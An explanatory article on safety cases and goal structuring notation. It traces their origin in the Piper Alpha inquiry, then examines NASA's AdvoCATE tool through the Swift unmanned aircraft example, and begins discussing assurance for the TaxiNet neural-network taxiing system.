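# Assurance case automation tools and safety cases for machine-learning systems

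## Safety cases, their notation and the tools

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A case for a car on paved roads, for example, does not show that the same car is safe on a mountain track. The developer or operator of a system such as an oil platform, a railway or an unmanned aircraft writes the safety case, and a regulator or independent assessor reads it before the system goes into service. "Assurance case" is a broader term that also covers arguments about security and other properties.

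People long assembled safety arguments by hand, often as diagrams with hundreds of boxes. Software can now do some of the work. AdvoCATE, a toolset from NASA's Ames Research Center, generates parts of an argument from engineering data, links them to test results and hazard records, and checks the result. More recently, researchers have tried using language models to write and critique safety arguments. Cars and aircraft now use machine learning, and the usual ways of showing that software is safe work poorly for it, so it matters which faults in an argument a tool can catch. A tool that tidies the diagram without strengthening the reasoning may even do harm, because people find a tidy diagram easier to believe.

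### Piper Alpha and the burden of proof

Safety cases owe their wide use to the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, started fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, presented its findings to the House of Commons two years later (Hansard, 1990). Cullen traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control. Senior managers at the operator, Occidental, had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe. Government inspectors had visited regularly and found deficiencies, some of which led to successful prosecutions, but the inspection system put too little weight on auditing how the company managed safety. Frank Dobson, answering for the opposition, said that Wakeham's department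 had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations.

Cullen recommended requiring each operator to identify the hazards of its own platform and show how it controlled them. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) described the old system as one set of rigid regulations for every installation, enforced by inspectors. Under the new system, an operator's safety case had to cover the company's safety management, the control of major hazards, a temporary refuge for the crew and the means of escape. A new platform could not start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. Regulations would mostly set goals and let operators choose how to meet them. The government accepted these conclusions. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), regulations implementing some of Cullen's principal recommendations took effect on 31 May 1993.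 Onshore plants with major hazards already had similar duties under regulations of 1984, but Cullen's report made the safety case prominent.

A fixed rule protects against the hazards foreseen when it was written, but a new kind of platform or aircraft may have others. A safety case helps the regulator address these because the operator, who knows the installation best, has to explain why it is safe. This makes the assessor's job harder, since the assessor has to judge an argument instead of checking a valve against a rule.

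The method spread from there to the British Ministry of Defence, which adopted it in a 2004 standard, and to the US regulators responsible for infusion pumps, drone flights and nuclear waste, which have each made some use of it (Denney, 2024, *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE*).

### Reading a diagram in goal structuring notation

A long argument in ordinary prose is hard to review because the reader has to work out which sentence supports which. Goal structuring notation (GSN) shows these links explicitly, breaking claims down step by step until they are supported directly by evidence. Researchers at the University of York developed GSN in the 1990s, and a group of its users published a standard for it in 2011.

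Denney and Pai's *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* explains the notation with a small argument about a lithium-polymer battery, a light rechargeable type common in drones. The top goal (GSN's word for a claim), labelled G1, is that failures of the battery system are acceptably tolerated. A context node beside it, C1, specifies which failures G1 covers by pointing to the failure modes and effects analysis, a document in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and what would follow.

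Two strategies lead down from G1. A strategy is the reasoning that breaks a claim into smaller ones. Strategy S1 takes the identified failure modes one at a time. The justification, in node J1, is that the different failure modes characterise the set of battery failures. S1 produces two smaller goals. G2 is that short circuits in the battery system are eliminated. G3 is that thermal runaway, a self-reinforcing rise in temperature that can end in fire, is acceptably mitigated. The branch under G2 ends at E1, a pointer to a short circuit analysis. GSN calls such a pointer to evidence a solution.

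G3 has nothing beneath it. A small diamond on the node marks it as undeveloped, meaning that the authors still owe an argument.

Strategy S2 is a separate argument for G1 based on redundancy, since the system has a spare battery. It depends on the assumption, in node A1, that the spare fails independently of the primary. S2 is also undeveloped, so it too carries a diamond. Two kinds of arrow join the nodes. "Is supported by" arrows run from a claim down through strategies to evidence, and "in context of" arrows attach the context, assumptions and justifications. The text in each node is only a label for something longer. C1, for example, could link to the whole failure analysis.

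GSN has a well-known alternative in the claims-arguments-evidence notation of the British firm Adelard, which presents the same kind of argument with different symbols.

Because the notation is so regular, Denney and Pai could define it mathematically. For them an argument structure is a triple ⟨N, l, →⟩. N is the set of nodes. The functions l give each node its type, description, metadata and development status. The relation → records which node connects to which, and it has to form a finite forest, that is, a collection of trees, so that no path loops back on itself and no node hangs from two parents. Five further conditions apply:

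- every root is a goal;
- arrows leave only goals and strategies;
- a goal does not lead directly to another goal;
- a strategy does not lead directly to another strategy or to evidence;
- only goals and strategies can be undeveloped.

The ban on linking one goal directly to another forces the author to insert a strategy that explains why the smaller claims add up to the larger one. Practitioners often ignore the ban, and AdvoCATE allows both conventions. The battery argument meets all five conditions, although two of its branches are unfinished. A program can check these conditions instantly without any information about batteries.

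An argument can have flaws that its diagram does not show. If the two batteries sit side by side, for example, a fire in the primary would reach the spare, and the assumption that they fail independently would be false. A defeater is a reason like this to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Denney and Pai's analysis of an argument includes looking for defeaters, fallacies, counter-evidence and what they call assurance deficits, which are gaps in knowledge that lower confidence in a claim. Engineers can respond to a defeater by changing the design (such as by adding a fireproof wall between the batteries), finding evidence that removes the doubt, or making a weaker claim.

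### Four kinds of check

A reviewer needs four kinds of check to find the possible faults in such an argument. For each kind, the table gives an invented fault in the battery argument.

| Check | What it tests | A fault that it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Structural check | The shape of the diagram, for example that there are no loops and that every claim leads to evidence | The thermal runaway goal has no evidence beneath it |
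| Consistency check | Whether the argument agrees with the hazard logs, requirements, models and test results it refers to | The failure analysis lists three failure modes, and the argument deals with two |
| Inference check | Whether a claim follows from the claims placed beneath it | The smaller claims concern the primary battery alone, and the conclusion concerns the whole battery system |
| Evidence check | Whether the evidence is true, relevant and strong enough for its claim | The short circuit analysis ignored vibration, which wears through insulation in flight |

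Software is well suited to structural checks. Denney and Pai give several examples of properties that a tool can verify. One of them, a rule that certain claims need at least two independent paths to evidence, comes close to a judgement of quality. But a program can only count the paths, so two test reports from the same faulty test rig would satisfy the rule.

For a consistency check, the tool also needs the engineering records in a form it can compare with the argument. The check assumes those records are correct. If the engineers overlooked a failure mode in the failure analysis, an argument that matches the analysis will pass the check even though both are wrong.

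Inferences are difficult to check because people write GSN claims in ordinary language. S1 depends on the list of failure modes being complete, and the diagram offers only a short assurance of this, in J1. A logic program can test an inference once somebody has translated the claims into a formal language, but the translation then needs checking too. Checking evidence requires looking outside the argument, at the test rig and the aircraft, and consulting someone who knows what vibration does to wiring.

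### What the tools do

Tools are useful partly because safety cases can be large. Denney and Pai mention a preliminary safety case for airport surface traffic surveillance that runs to about 200 pages, and one slice of an unmanned aircraft safety argument that contains more than 500 elements. Tools also help because safety cases keep changing. Engineers revise the design while colleagues are still writing the argument, and in practice the two groups reconcile their documents mainly at project milestones, so the safety case can be out of date in between. After launch, the operator is supposed to update the case as experience confirms or refutes its assumptions.

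The best-known directory of GSN tools is *Tools*, a web page from the Safety Critical Systems Club, whose working group maintains the GSN standard. It listed eight tools when it was last updated on 30 May 2025. The club endorses none of them and takes most of the descriptions from the suppliers' publicity, so a listing is evidence only that a tool exists. One entry, D-Case Editor, appears to have had no update since 2011, and the version details for two of the commercial products date from October 2022. The maker of Astah is withdrawing its stand-alone GSN editor but keeping the notation in a larger product, Astah System Safety.

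Every tool on the list can produce a diagram. Adelard's ASCE is a mature commercial diagram editor, and gsn2x is a small open-source program that turns a plain text file into a diagram. Many of the tools also link the diagram to other documents. SafeTbox connects an argument to fault trees and hazard analyses in a widely used modelling program, and NOR-STA, a web application, connects it to document stores such as SharePoint. These links save a reviewer a great deal of searching, but on their own they show only where the evidence is.

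Far fewer tools generate any of the argument. AdvoCATE does so from argument patterns, which are reusable templates with blanks for the facts of one system. Filling the blanks is called instantiation. Astah System Safety can convert a design model's requirements into goals and its blocks into solutions. When Denney and Pai wrote their paper, users of most other tools instantiated patterns by copying and pasting. Denney and Pai expected automation to make review easier as well, because people could review the pattern, which is usually much smaller than the arguments generated from it. But a mistake in the pattern will appear in every argument the tool generates from it.

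AdvoCATE also has a query language. A safety engineer can query which claims still lack support, or how the argument deals with the high-risk hazards, and get a partial view of a diagram too large to read whole. AdvoCATE verifies structural properties, and D-Case Editor has prototype functions that check types and the consistency of the description.

Some scores measure an argument's progress, such as its size or the share of its high-level claims that have been developed. AdvoCATE can compute these, but an argument can score 100 per cent on progress and still be very poor. Other scores are meant to express how much confidence the argument deserves. NOR-STA lets assessors record their appraisal of an argument, and researchers have proposed calculating confidence with Bayesian networks, which combine the probabilities of many uncertain statements, or with Dempster–Shafer theory, which combines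 degrees of belief.

Denney and Pai hypothesize that automation in AdvoCATE will save time and effort and reduce the potential to create "ill-formed/inadequate arguments". Software that applies the rules of GSN can find ill-formed arguments, but a person or a tool has to check the records, the inferences and the evidence to find inadequate ones.

### Why learned components are hard to argue about

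A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in a camera image. It is harder to cover with a safety argument than conventional aircraft software. For that software, engineers write down what it must do, trace every requirement to the code that implements it, test each one, and measure how much of the code the tests run. The safety argument can then have a goal for each requirement and a test report under each goal.

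*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describes where this breaks down. Requirements are hard to write because nobody can state, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like, so the intended behaviour is largely implicit in the training examples. Tracing fails because the numerical weights inside a network have no meaning that a person could match to a requirement. Test coverage also stops distinguishing thorough testing from negligent testing. In a conventional program, low coverage means that some branch of the code has never run, but every input to a neural network exercises all of its neurons to some degree, so a single test can yield 100 per cent coverage.

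A trained network is still not random. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that its outputs follow the statistics of the training data and that similar inputs get consistent responses. But it is hard to know how far that consistency extends. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, warned in a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities that such systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality or the model itself. A good test score therefore supports a claim about real operation only to the extent that the test set resembles real operation. In the battery argument, the context node showed which failures to consider. The description of the environment matters much more in an argument about a learned component. If the weather, the cameras or the runway markings differ from those in the data, previously sound evidence may no longer support its claim. Retraining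 raises the same concern, because the earlier test results are for a different model.

Developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on the less powerful hardware of an aircraft. The conversion can introduce small discrepancies, so the argument also has to show that the installed network behaves like the one they tested.

These difficulties hardly affect the structure of the diagram, so an argument about a neural network can pass every structural check as easily as one about a battery. They make the inference checks harder, because statistical results have to support claims about safety, and the evidence checks harder, because somebody has to decide whether the data were good enough.

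Regulators do not yet agree on what counts as good evidence. The draft aviation standard ED-324, also known as ARP6983, concentrates on how a team collects data and trains, verifies and installs a model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is uneasy about this emphasis on process and wants more attention to the finished product. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for properties of the trained model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of its data, and to show that the deployed system meets them. This concern is reasonable, because records of careful training give some reason to expect a good model but do not measure the properties of the installed one.

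### Which rules call for a safety case

UL 4600 is a standard for products that operate without human supervision, mainly self-driving cars. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a claim-based safety case. According to UL, the standard prescribes the topics the case must address. The third edition added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023) and kept the safety case as its central requirement.

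ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), applies to AI in the safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles. According to its introduction, AI has so many uses in vehicles, and the technology changes so fast, that ISO could not write detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document instead sets out principles to help each project build its own assurance argument. One clause covers how to structure and evaluate that argument, and another section covers re-evaluating it periodically once the vehicle is on the road. ISO already lists the document as due for revision. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, applies the method to an object detector.

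Aviation is less settled. EASA published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In a summary of its approach, EASA tells authorities to ask applicants how their evidence connects to the safety assessment. This is similar to a safety case, but EASA does not use the term in the summary. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first release of ED-324 in mid-2026, but EUROCAE, the European body writing it jointly with the engineering society SAE, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first release will not cover aviation's two highest assurance levels, which apply to equipment whose failure would have the most serious consequences.

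The FAA works case by case. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on a way to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a function of low criticality. The agreement is based on a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. But the FAA has accepted full safety cases for drone flights. Denney lists several that NASA prepared for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, including one for the first such flight the FAA approved in the national airspace.

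The published scopes and summaries of these documents do not require developers to use GSN or any particular tool. ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example argument structure, but it is in an annex that ISO labels informative, and therefore not binding. Elsewhere in safety engineering, Denney and Pai found that some guidelines require a graphical notation, others make it optional, and some do not explicitly require an argument at all.

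## AdvoCATE and the Swift unmanned aircraft

The Swift was an experimental unmanned electric aircraft. NASA's Ames Research Center was still developing it when Denney and Pai (2012) began converting its requirements tables into safety arguments. Many of the published examples of AdvoCATE's use come from the Swift's safety case. These examples contain no learned component, and they deal with hazards such as overloaded wires and loose fasteners, so it is easy to follow how the tool works.

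### From diagram editor to safety record

Denney and Pai developed safety cases themselves before they built the AdvoCATE tool. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney recalls that safety cases were "a lot of work" and says AdvoCATE "makes our own jobs easier".

Denney, Pai and Pohl described the first version in *AdvoCATE* (2012). It was an editor for GSN diagrams that could also exchange files with other safety case editors, attach machine-generated fragments to a hand-drawn argument, and count what the argument contained. Nodes could carry metadata in the form of short machine-readable tags, such as a hazard's number or a risk's likelihood and severity. The tags also set a node's colour, with red for high risks and green for low-level requirements. If a node had several tags, the first one decided the colour, so a node tagged first as a low-level requirement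 and then as a high risk would appear green.

AdvoCATE gained patterns next, and by 2024 it held most of the records behind a safety case as well as the argument. Denney lists logs of hazards, requirements and evidence. The evidence log separates design-stage evidence from evidence gathered during operation, and gives each item a version and a status such as "pending". The tool also holds performance indicators, which compare measurements from operation with target values. NASA's web page *AdvoCATE* calls the whole collection an integrated assurance model and credits some of the funding to Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

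The collection includes bow-tie diagrams. A bow-tie has a dangerous event in the middle, such as two aircraft coming too close to each other, with the threats that could cause it on the left and the possible harm on the right. Barriers along the paths on the left prevent the event, and those on the right limit the damage. According to *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case* (Clothier, Denney and Pai, 2017), Denney and Pai first used bow-ties to derive airworthiness requirements for an unmanned rotorcraft, and then in a safety case for small drones flying beyond the pilot's line of sight.

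With the records and the argument in one program, a consistency check can compare the two directly.

Outsiders can get AdvoCATE on request. NASA's *TC4 ARC Accomplishments*, which lists software from Ames, describes the tool as open source but names Denney as the contact, while several other entries give a public code repository.

### What a pattern adds to an argument

The battery argument in the previous section was a structure ⟨N, l, →⟩, a forest of typed nodes that obeyed five rules. A pattern has to describe many possible arguments at once. Denney and Pai (2015), in *Safety Case Patterns*, define one as a tuple ⟨N, l, p, m, c, →⟩. The five rules still apply, but the nodes no longer have to form a forest, and there are three new functions:

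- p gives a node its parameter, which is a blank with a name and a type. In the goal "Hazard {h1 :: string} is mitigated", the blank has the name h1 and the type "string", which means any text.
- m gives a link its multiplicity, a range L..H for the number of copies that the finished argument may contain. The range 0..1 makes a branch optional.
- c governs choices. Where the pattern offers several ways to develop a node, the finished argument must use at least L of them and at most H.

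The relation → may also loop back to an earlier node. This recursion lets a small pattern handle a hazard that breaks down into lower-level hazards, to whatever depth the engineers' analysis went. Such a structure is formally called a directed hypergraph, because a single link can run from one node to a set of alternatives.

Denney and Pai add three restrictions to keep patterns usable. Every loop needs an exit, or the argument would never end. Fixed text that can repeat must lead to a blank, so that the data determine the number of copies. A node in a pattern may have two parents, but each node in the finished argument must have only one.

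The meaning of a pattern is the set of arguments it can become. Each of four steps makes a pattern more specific: filling in a blank, choosing among alternatives, fixing the number of copies, and unrolling a loop. Denney and Pai write P ⊑ P′ if a series of these steps turns P into P′. Once no choices remain, the result is an ordinary argument.

A pattern also comes with documentation that describes its purpose and when an engineer should or should not use it. The instantiation algorithm does not use this documentation, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the pattern suits the system.

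### From a hazard table to an argument

Engineers recorded their analysis of the Swift's hazards in a table with columns for hazards, causes, modes, mitigations and safety requirements. A mode is a form the hazard takes, such as a switch that sticks open.

Denney and Pai wrote a pattern to fit this table. Its top goal is that a hazard is mitigated, and the argument for this can go through the lower-level hazards, through the causes and modes, or through a mitigation mechanism. The last strategy leads to a goal that some safety requirement holds.

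The data for the blanks go into a table that Denney and Pai call a P-table. Each column corresponds to a blank in the pattern, and each row holds the values for one path through the pattern. Because arguments branch, each row also needs a join point, which identifies the one place in the growing argument where its path begins. A join point is a pair, such as ⟨G1, HR1.4⟩, made up of a node in the pattern and a value already used to fill that node.

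The algorithm works through the rows in order. It finds the join point, adds any fixed text the pattern puts between that point and the next blank, fills the blank, and moves to the next column. The table below follows the ten rows of the Swift example. The paper's P-table shows only identifiers, and the descriptions come from the hazard table.

| Row | Joins at | New values | What the row adds to the argument |
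|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | HR1.4 | Goal: avionics system failure is mitigated |
| 2 | HR1.4 | HR1.4.5 | Strategy over lower-level hazards; goal for the failure of a flight-critical system |
| 3 | HR1.4.5 | HR1.4.5.3, MI1.4.5, RG1.4.3 | Goal for the loss of "Bank A"; redundancy strategy; goal that flight-critical systems are dually redundant |
| 4 | HR1.4.5.3 | C1.4.5.3-1 | Strategy over causes and modes; goal for electrical overload |
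| 5 | HR1.4.5.3 | C1.4.5.3-2 | Goal for mechanical decoupling |
| 6 | C1.4.5.3-1 | MI1.4.5.3-1, RG2.1.7 | Wire-sizing strategy; goal that wires can bear the rated load plus a safety margin |
| 7 | C1.4.5.3-2 | MI1.4.5.3-2, RG.166 | Fastener-design strategy; goal that all fasteners have locking mechanisms |
| 8 | C1.4.5.3-2 | MI1.4.5.3-3, PF1.5 | Pre-flight check strategy; goal that the checklist covers fasteners |
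| 9 | HR1.4.5 | HR1.4.5.5 | Goal for switch failure |
| 10 | HR1.4.5.5 | MO1.4.5.5 | Strategy over causes and modes; goal for a switch that sticks open |

The branch about wires comes from rows 1 to 4 and row 6. Avionics failure includes the failure of a flight-critical system, which includes the loss of Bank A. An electrical overload could cause that loss. The mitigation is to size the wires properly, which produces requirement RG2.1.7. Together, the ten rows produce 11 goals and eight strategies.

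The last branch ends at the switch that sticks open, because this excerpt of the hazard table lists no mitigation for it. This leaves a gap in the diagram that a structural check can find.

The argument so far contains no evidence, which a second pattern adds. This pattern starts from the first pattern's final goal, that a safety requirement holds. It breaks the requirement into lower-level requirements, or into requirements for particular parts of the aircraft, and continues down to verification methods and their results. Just above each result is an evidence assertion, the claim about what that result shows. Denney and Pai treat this claim as fixed text because the data for it may not exist when the tool builds the argument. Their example of a generated argument contains five such claims, each consisting only of the words "Evidence Assertion", so someone still has to write an explanation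 of how the test relates to the requirement.

The 2015 memorandum also includes a theorem that the algorithm produces a valid instance of the pattern if the pattern meets the three restrictions and the table complies with the pattern. If the table is incomplete, the algorithm produces a valid upper part of an instance. Denney and Pai sketch the proof by going through the table row by row and showing that the argument is still valid after each addition. The theorem rules out a large class of drawing errors, such as stray nodes and missing strategies, but it doesn't show whether the values in the table are right.

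### Two labels that changed on the way

Denney and Pai's paper prints the hazard table, the P-table and the generated argument, and the three do not quite agree.

The requirement for locking fasteners is RF.166 in the hazard table but RG.166 in the P-table, and the generated goal repeats RG.166. The nearby requirements RG1.4.3 and RG2.1.7 begin with RG, so someone may have typed the familiar prefix out of habit. The hazard table may instead have the wrong letter, which the P-table corrects.

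The other mistake is that mechanical decoupling (C1.4.5.3-2) is treated as a hazard mode, although the hazard table lists it as a cause of losing Bank A. Rows 7 and 8 of the P-table join at ⟨G3, C1.4.5.3-2⟩, and G3 is the pattern's node for hazard modes, so the tool generated a goal that "Hazard mode" C1.4.5.3-2 is managed. Electrical overload, which is in the same column of the hazard table, correctly became a hazard cause.

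Both changes happened between the hazard table and the P-table, and the algorithm then copied them into the argument. They may have been introduced only when the paper was prepared, in which case the Swift's own records could be correct. In a real safety case, an assessor who looked up RG.166 might find nothing or an unrelated requirement. An engineer who listed all the hazard causes to check that each had a mitigation would miss mechanical decoupling.

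A discrepancy in row 3 is less certain. The hazard table lists redundancy as the mitigation for the failure of a flight-critical system in general. The P-table puts redundancy in the row that introduces the loss of Bank A, so the algorithm attaches the redundancy argument there, one level lower. This could be deliberate, since redundancy would presumably help with the loss of a single bank.

The generated argument still follows all the rules of GSN. It has one root and no loops, and there is a strategy between every goal and the goals beneath it. Checking every identifier against the hazard table would have caught the changed requirement number. Stricter types could have caught the misplaced cause. The headings of the P-table distinguish causes from modes, and the theory requires each value to match the type of its blank, but the published pattern gives every blank the type "string", so a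 cause fits in the blank for a mode.

*Trusta* (2023), a paper on formal methods and language models for assurance cases, singles out AdvoCATE for its relatively high automation but questions how well P-tables would handle intricate or unconventional cases. The Swift excerpt is straightforward and conventional, yet its P-table contains at least one mislabelled entry.

### Proofs about the autopilot's code

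Patterns can also bring the results of other programs into an argument. The main example is AutoCert, which analyses source code and tries to prove that it meets a specification. Engineers using such programs usually cite only the output, in a solution node. In *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification*, Denney and Pai (2013) object that this gives a reviewer little basis for judging whether the output is trustworthy or suits the claim. They propose making the program's reasoning part of the argument.

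The demonstration uses the Swift's autopilot. One goal in its safety case is that the code for a certain controller correctly computes the setting of the ailerons, the wing surfaces that make an aircraft roll. AutoCert cannot work with a claim in ordinary English, so the engineer chooses "Formalize" from a menu and fills in a short form. AdvoCATE then adds a formal version of the claim, which is that a particular output variable has the property desired(aileron). It also adds the goals of showing that the formal requirement is a valid translation of the informal one and that the chosen variable is the right one.

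Next, AdvoCATE calls AutoCert. AutoCert infers facts that should be true at particular places in the code and produces verification conditions, small logical statements that must hold for the claim to follow. Automated theorem provers try to prove them. At line 542 of one autopilot file, AutoCert reduced the aileron property to two verification conditions and a simpler property, that another variable holds the error in the aircraft's roll. The prover SPASS proved both conditions. The roll error depended in turn on a heading error computed earlier in the file, and AutoCert continued tracing these dependencies.

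AdvoCATE converts this information into a P-table, uses it to fill in a pattern that Denney and Pai wrote to match AutoCert's reasoning, and attaches the result beneath the formal claim. A reviewer can then see each step, the assumptions and the relevant line of code. If AutoCert cannot break a property down any further, the pattern has a branch for human inspection. Denney and Pai also relate these links to objectives in DO-333, the aviation guidance on formal methods, which calls for source code to be traced to low-level requirements.

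AdvoCATE contributes most to the substance of an argument under the aileron goal, where a theorem prover has checked much of the reasoning. In the hazard argument, nothing checks that the lower goals are enough to establish the higher one. The doubts that remain under the aileron goal are mostly about how the proofs relate to the original English claim and to the physical aircraft. The published diagram shows no support beneath either of the two goals about the translation, so readers must trust that desired(aileron) captures what "correct" meant in English. The argument also assumes that the program's altitude variable represents the aircraft's current altitude, and the proofs would still be valid if a faulty sensor supplied the wrong value.

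Most of the argument has no such proofs supporting it. AdvoCATE allows ordinary language in every node, unlike approaches that encode the whole argument in logic.

### Questions and checks

Another part of the Swift case deals with the hazard that the nose pitches down unexpectedly during descent and landing, which could destroy the aircraft and damage the runway. Denney and Pai use it to show how an engineer or assessor can search an argument. This query finds every goal tagged as relating to a regulation, along with everything beneath those goals:

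`isGoal & hasAttribute(regulation) | isBelow(isGoal & hasAttribute(regulation))`

AdvoCATE returned two small fragments, neither yet linked to evidence. One concerned the rate of descent and the other keeping close to the target approach speed. If an assessor narrows the search to one regulation, such as the American rule on approach speeds, only the second fragment remains. The query finds only goals that someone has tagged as regulatory, so an empty result could mean either that there are no gaps or that no one added the tags.

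Each time the user saves an argument diagram, AdvoCATE also checks it for loops, duplicate identifiers, extra roots, nodes with several parents and goals that lead straight to other goals. The user chooses whether AdvoCATE reports each of these as an error, as a warning or not at all.

Users can also write their own properties. Denney and Pai tested whether the nose-pitch argument was internally complete, by which they mean that every goal has a path to evidence. The argument failed the test, and the tool listed the goals that caused the failure. This is useful because a person reading a diagram of that size could easily overlook an unsupported goal.

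Elsewhere in the paper, Denney and Pai describe internal completeness as the condition that all paths from all claims lead to evidence, but the property they ran requires only that each goal have some supported path beneath it. Suppose the engineers finish the thermal runaway branch of the battery argument but never develop the strategy about the spare battery, one of the argument's two main strategies. The argument would still pass, because the top goal has a path to evidence through the short circuit analysis and the other two goals have evidence as well. AdvoCATE's to-do list, which collects every node still marked as undeveloped, would show the omission.

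### Counting claims

The 2012 paper describes a large fragment of the Swift case with 533 nodes: 220 goals, 107 strategies, 133 contexts, 65 pieces of evidence, five assumptions and three justifications. Sixty-three of the goals were undeveloped, including "Modem interface is correct". Another six goals still had blanks, including one about the failure of "Subsystem X".

Denney and colleagues derive progress measures from these counts, including coverage, the share of claims that have been developed. For this fragment, coverage was 157 out of 220, or 0.71.

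In the later version of the tool, users can define metrics in the query language. The example in the full account is

`developedClaimRatio = #(isGoal & isTBD)/#isGoal`

Here, `isTBD` picks out goals that are still "to be developed", so the formula gives the share of undeveloped claims. Denney and Pai explain it that way, but the metric is named as if it gave the share of developed claims. For the Swift fragment, the formula would give 63 out of 220, or 0.29, and a finished argument would score zero. Denney and Pai suggest using the metric to support decisions at project milestones. A manager who saw only the name and the number could conclude that less than a third of the work was done, or approve an argument with a score of 1, in which every claim was still undeveloped. The tool's checks would not catch the mismatch between name and formula, because the formula is valid.

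The fragment has 107 strategies but only three nodes that justify a step in the reasoning, and this ratio deserves more attention than either of these scores. The shortage is probably less severe than it looks, because the fragment includes output from AutoCert, where the prover does much of the justifying. But a reviewer of the hand-made strategies would still have had to supply most of the reasons without help from the diagram.

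### Large arguments and real flights

AdvoCATE has produced much larger arguments than the Swift's. Colleagues of Denney and Pai at Ames used pattern instantiation to turn more than 500 requirements for a model of a twin-engine transport aircraft into an argument with well over 2,000 nodes. Drawing that argument by hand would be slow, especially if it had to be redrawn after each change to the requirements.

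A diagram of 2,000 nodes is too large to take in at once, so AdvoCATE has two ways to divide one up. It can fold a branch into a single node that the reader can open. A folded node counts as undeveloped if anything inside it is undeveloped, so folding does not hide unfinished work. Users can also split an argument into modules that refer to one another.

Denney and Pai give the example of a system that used ground radar to keep drones away from other aircraft. The undivided version of the argument about avoiding aircraft has an assumption node for the claim that the radar reliably detects and tracks intruders. The modular version instead refers to a separate module about detection, where the engineers have to argue for that claim.

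NASA used safety cases to obtain permission for actual flights. *Technology and Tool Development to Support Safety and Mission Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2017) describes AdvoCATE as proven in unmanned aircraft missions. Denney's list of safety cases for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight begins with flights over Alaska, some of them for NASA's Earth scientists. At Crows Landing, a Californian airfield, several drones shared a defined area monitored by ground radar, some within their pilots' sight and some beyond it. The safety case for Crows Landing supported the FAA's first approval of such a flight in the national airspace. A later case covered Reno-Stead, an airport without a control tower, where the drones had to share the airspace with private aircraft.

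These approvals show that the FAA found the safety cases acceptable, but they are weak evidence about AdvoCATE. The FAA was judging whether the flights were safe, which depended on the radar, the procedures and the choice of location. A good safety case written in a word processor might also have been approved.

Denney and Pai hypothesize that automation saves effort in creating and evaluating arguments and leads to fewer ill-formed or inadequate ones, but they do not test this. Their paper reports no working hours, error counts or comparison with a team working by hand. They say the hypothesis rests partly on their own experience with safety cases that went through regulatory scrutiny, and they plan to evaluate the tool on other aviation projects. In an earlier report on the Swift, they scored its safety case for coverage, automation and understandability, but scores for a single argument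 cannot show how a hand-made version would have compared.

The time saving is easy to believe for an argument with 2,000 nodes, and the theorem and the automatic checks should prevent most ill-formed arguments. The claim about inadequate arguments has much less support, since a mislabelled hazard cause was not caught in the Swift example. The claim about evaluation is also uncertain. Denney told NASA in 2020 that evaluators of safety cases were key users of the tool, but that he and Pai had no experience of evaluating one and needed "insight from decision makers".

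## AdvoCATE and a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft

The Swift's autopilot was conventional code that a prover could analyse. Denney, Pai and their colleagues have since applied their methods to an unmanned aircraft that uses a neural network to work out its position as it taxis along a runway. The safety argument must depend on how well the network interprets camera images, so the group added quantitative measures to the safety case. Some measure the aircraft's position during a single taxi run. Others are failure counts over many runs, which an operator can use to compare the risk in service with the risk that the regulator approved.

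### The taxiing system and its claims

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) calls the system TaxiNet. Its video comes from a camera on the wing, pointed towards the aircraft's nose. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes the learned component that processes this video as a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images. The network has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable weights, and its input is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels.

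The network estimates the aircraft's cross-track error and heading error from each image. The cross-track error is the distance between the nose wheel and the runway centreline, with a sign that shows which side the aircraft is on. The heading error is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's. A conventional controller steers by these estimates, so a wrong estimate can take the aircraft away from the centreline even if the controller works correctly.

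The safety claim is that the aircraft does not run off the side of the runway. The performance claim is that it stays within 2 metres of the centreline for the whole taxi run without stopping too often. Asaadi and colleagues' industrial partners got these objectives from professional pilots. Staying within 2 metres supports the safety claim because it leaves room on both sides, but an aircraft 3 metres off the centreline can still be well inside the runway's edge. The group leaves out the separate claim that the aircraft avoids obstacles on the runway.

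Other groups have worked on similar systems. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) demonstrates a separate protective architecture for a neural network used in taxiing. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has tested automated taxiing based on machine learning with a Cessna Caravan at NASA Ames.

### Five barriers against leaving the runway

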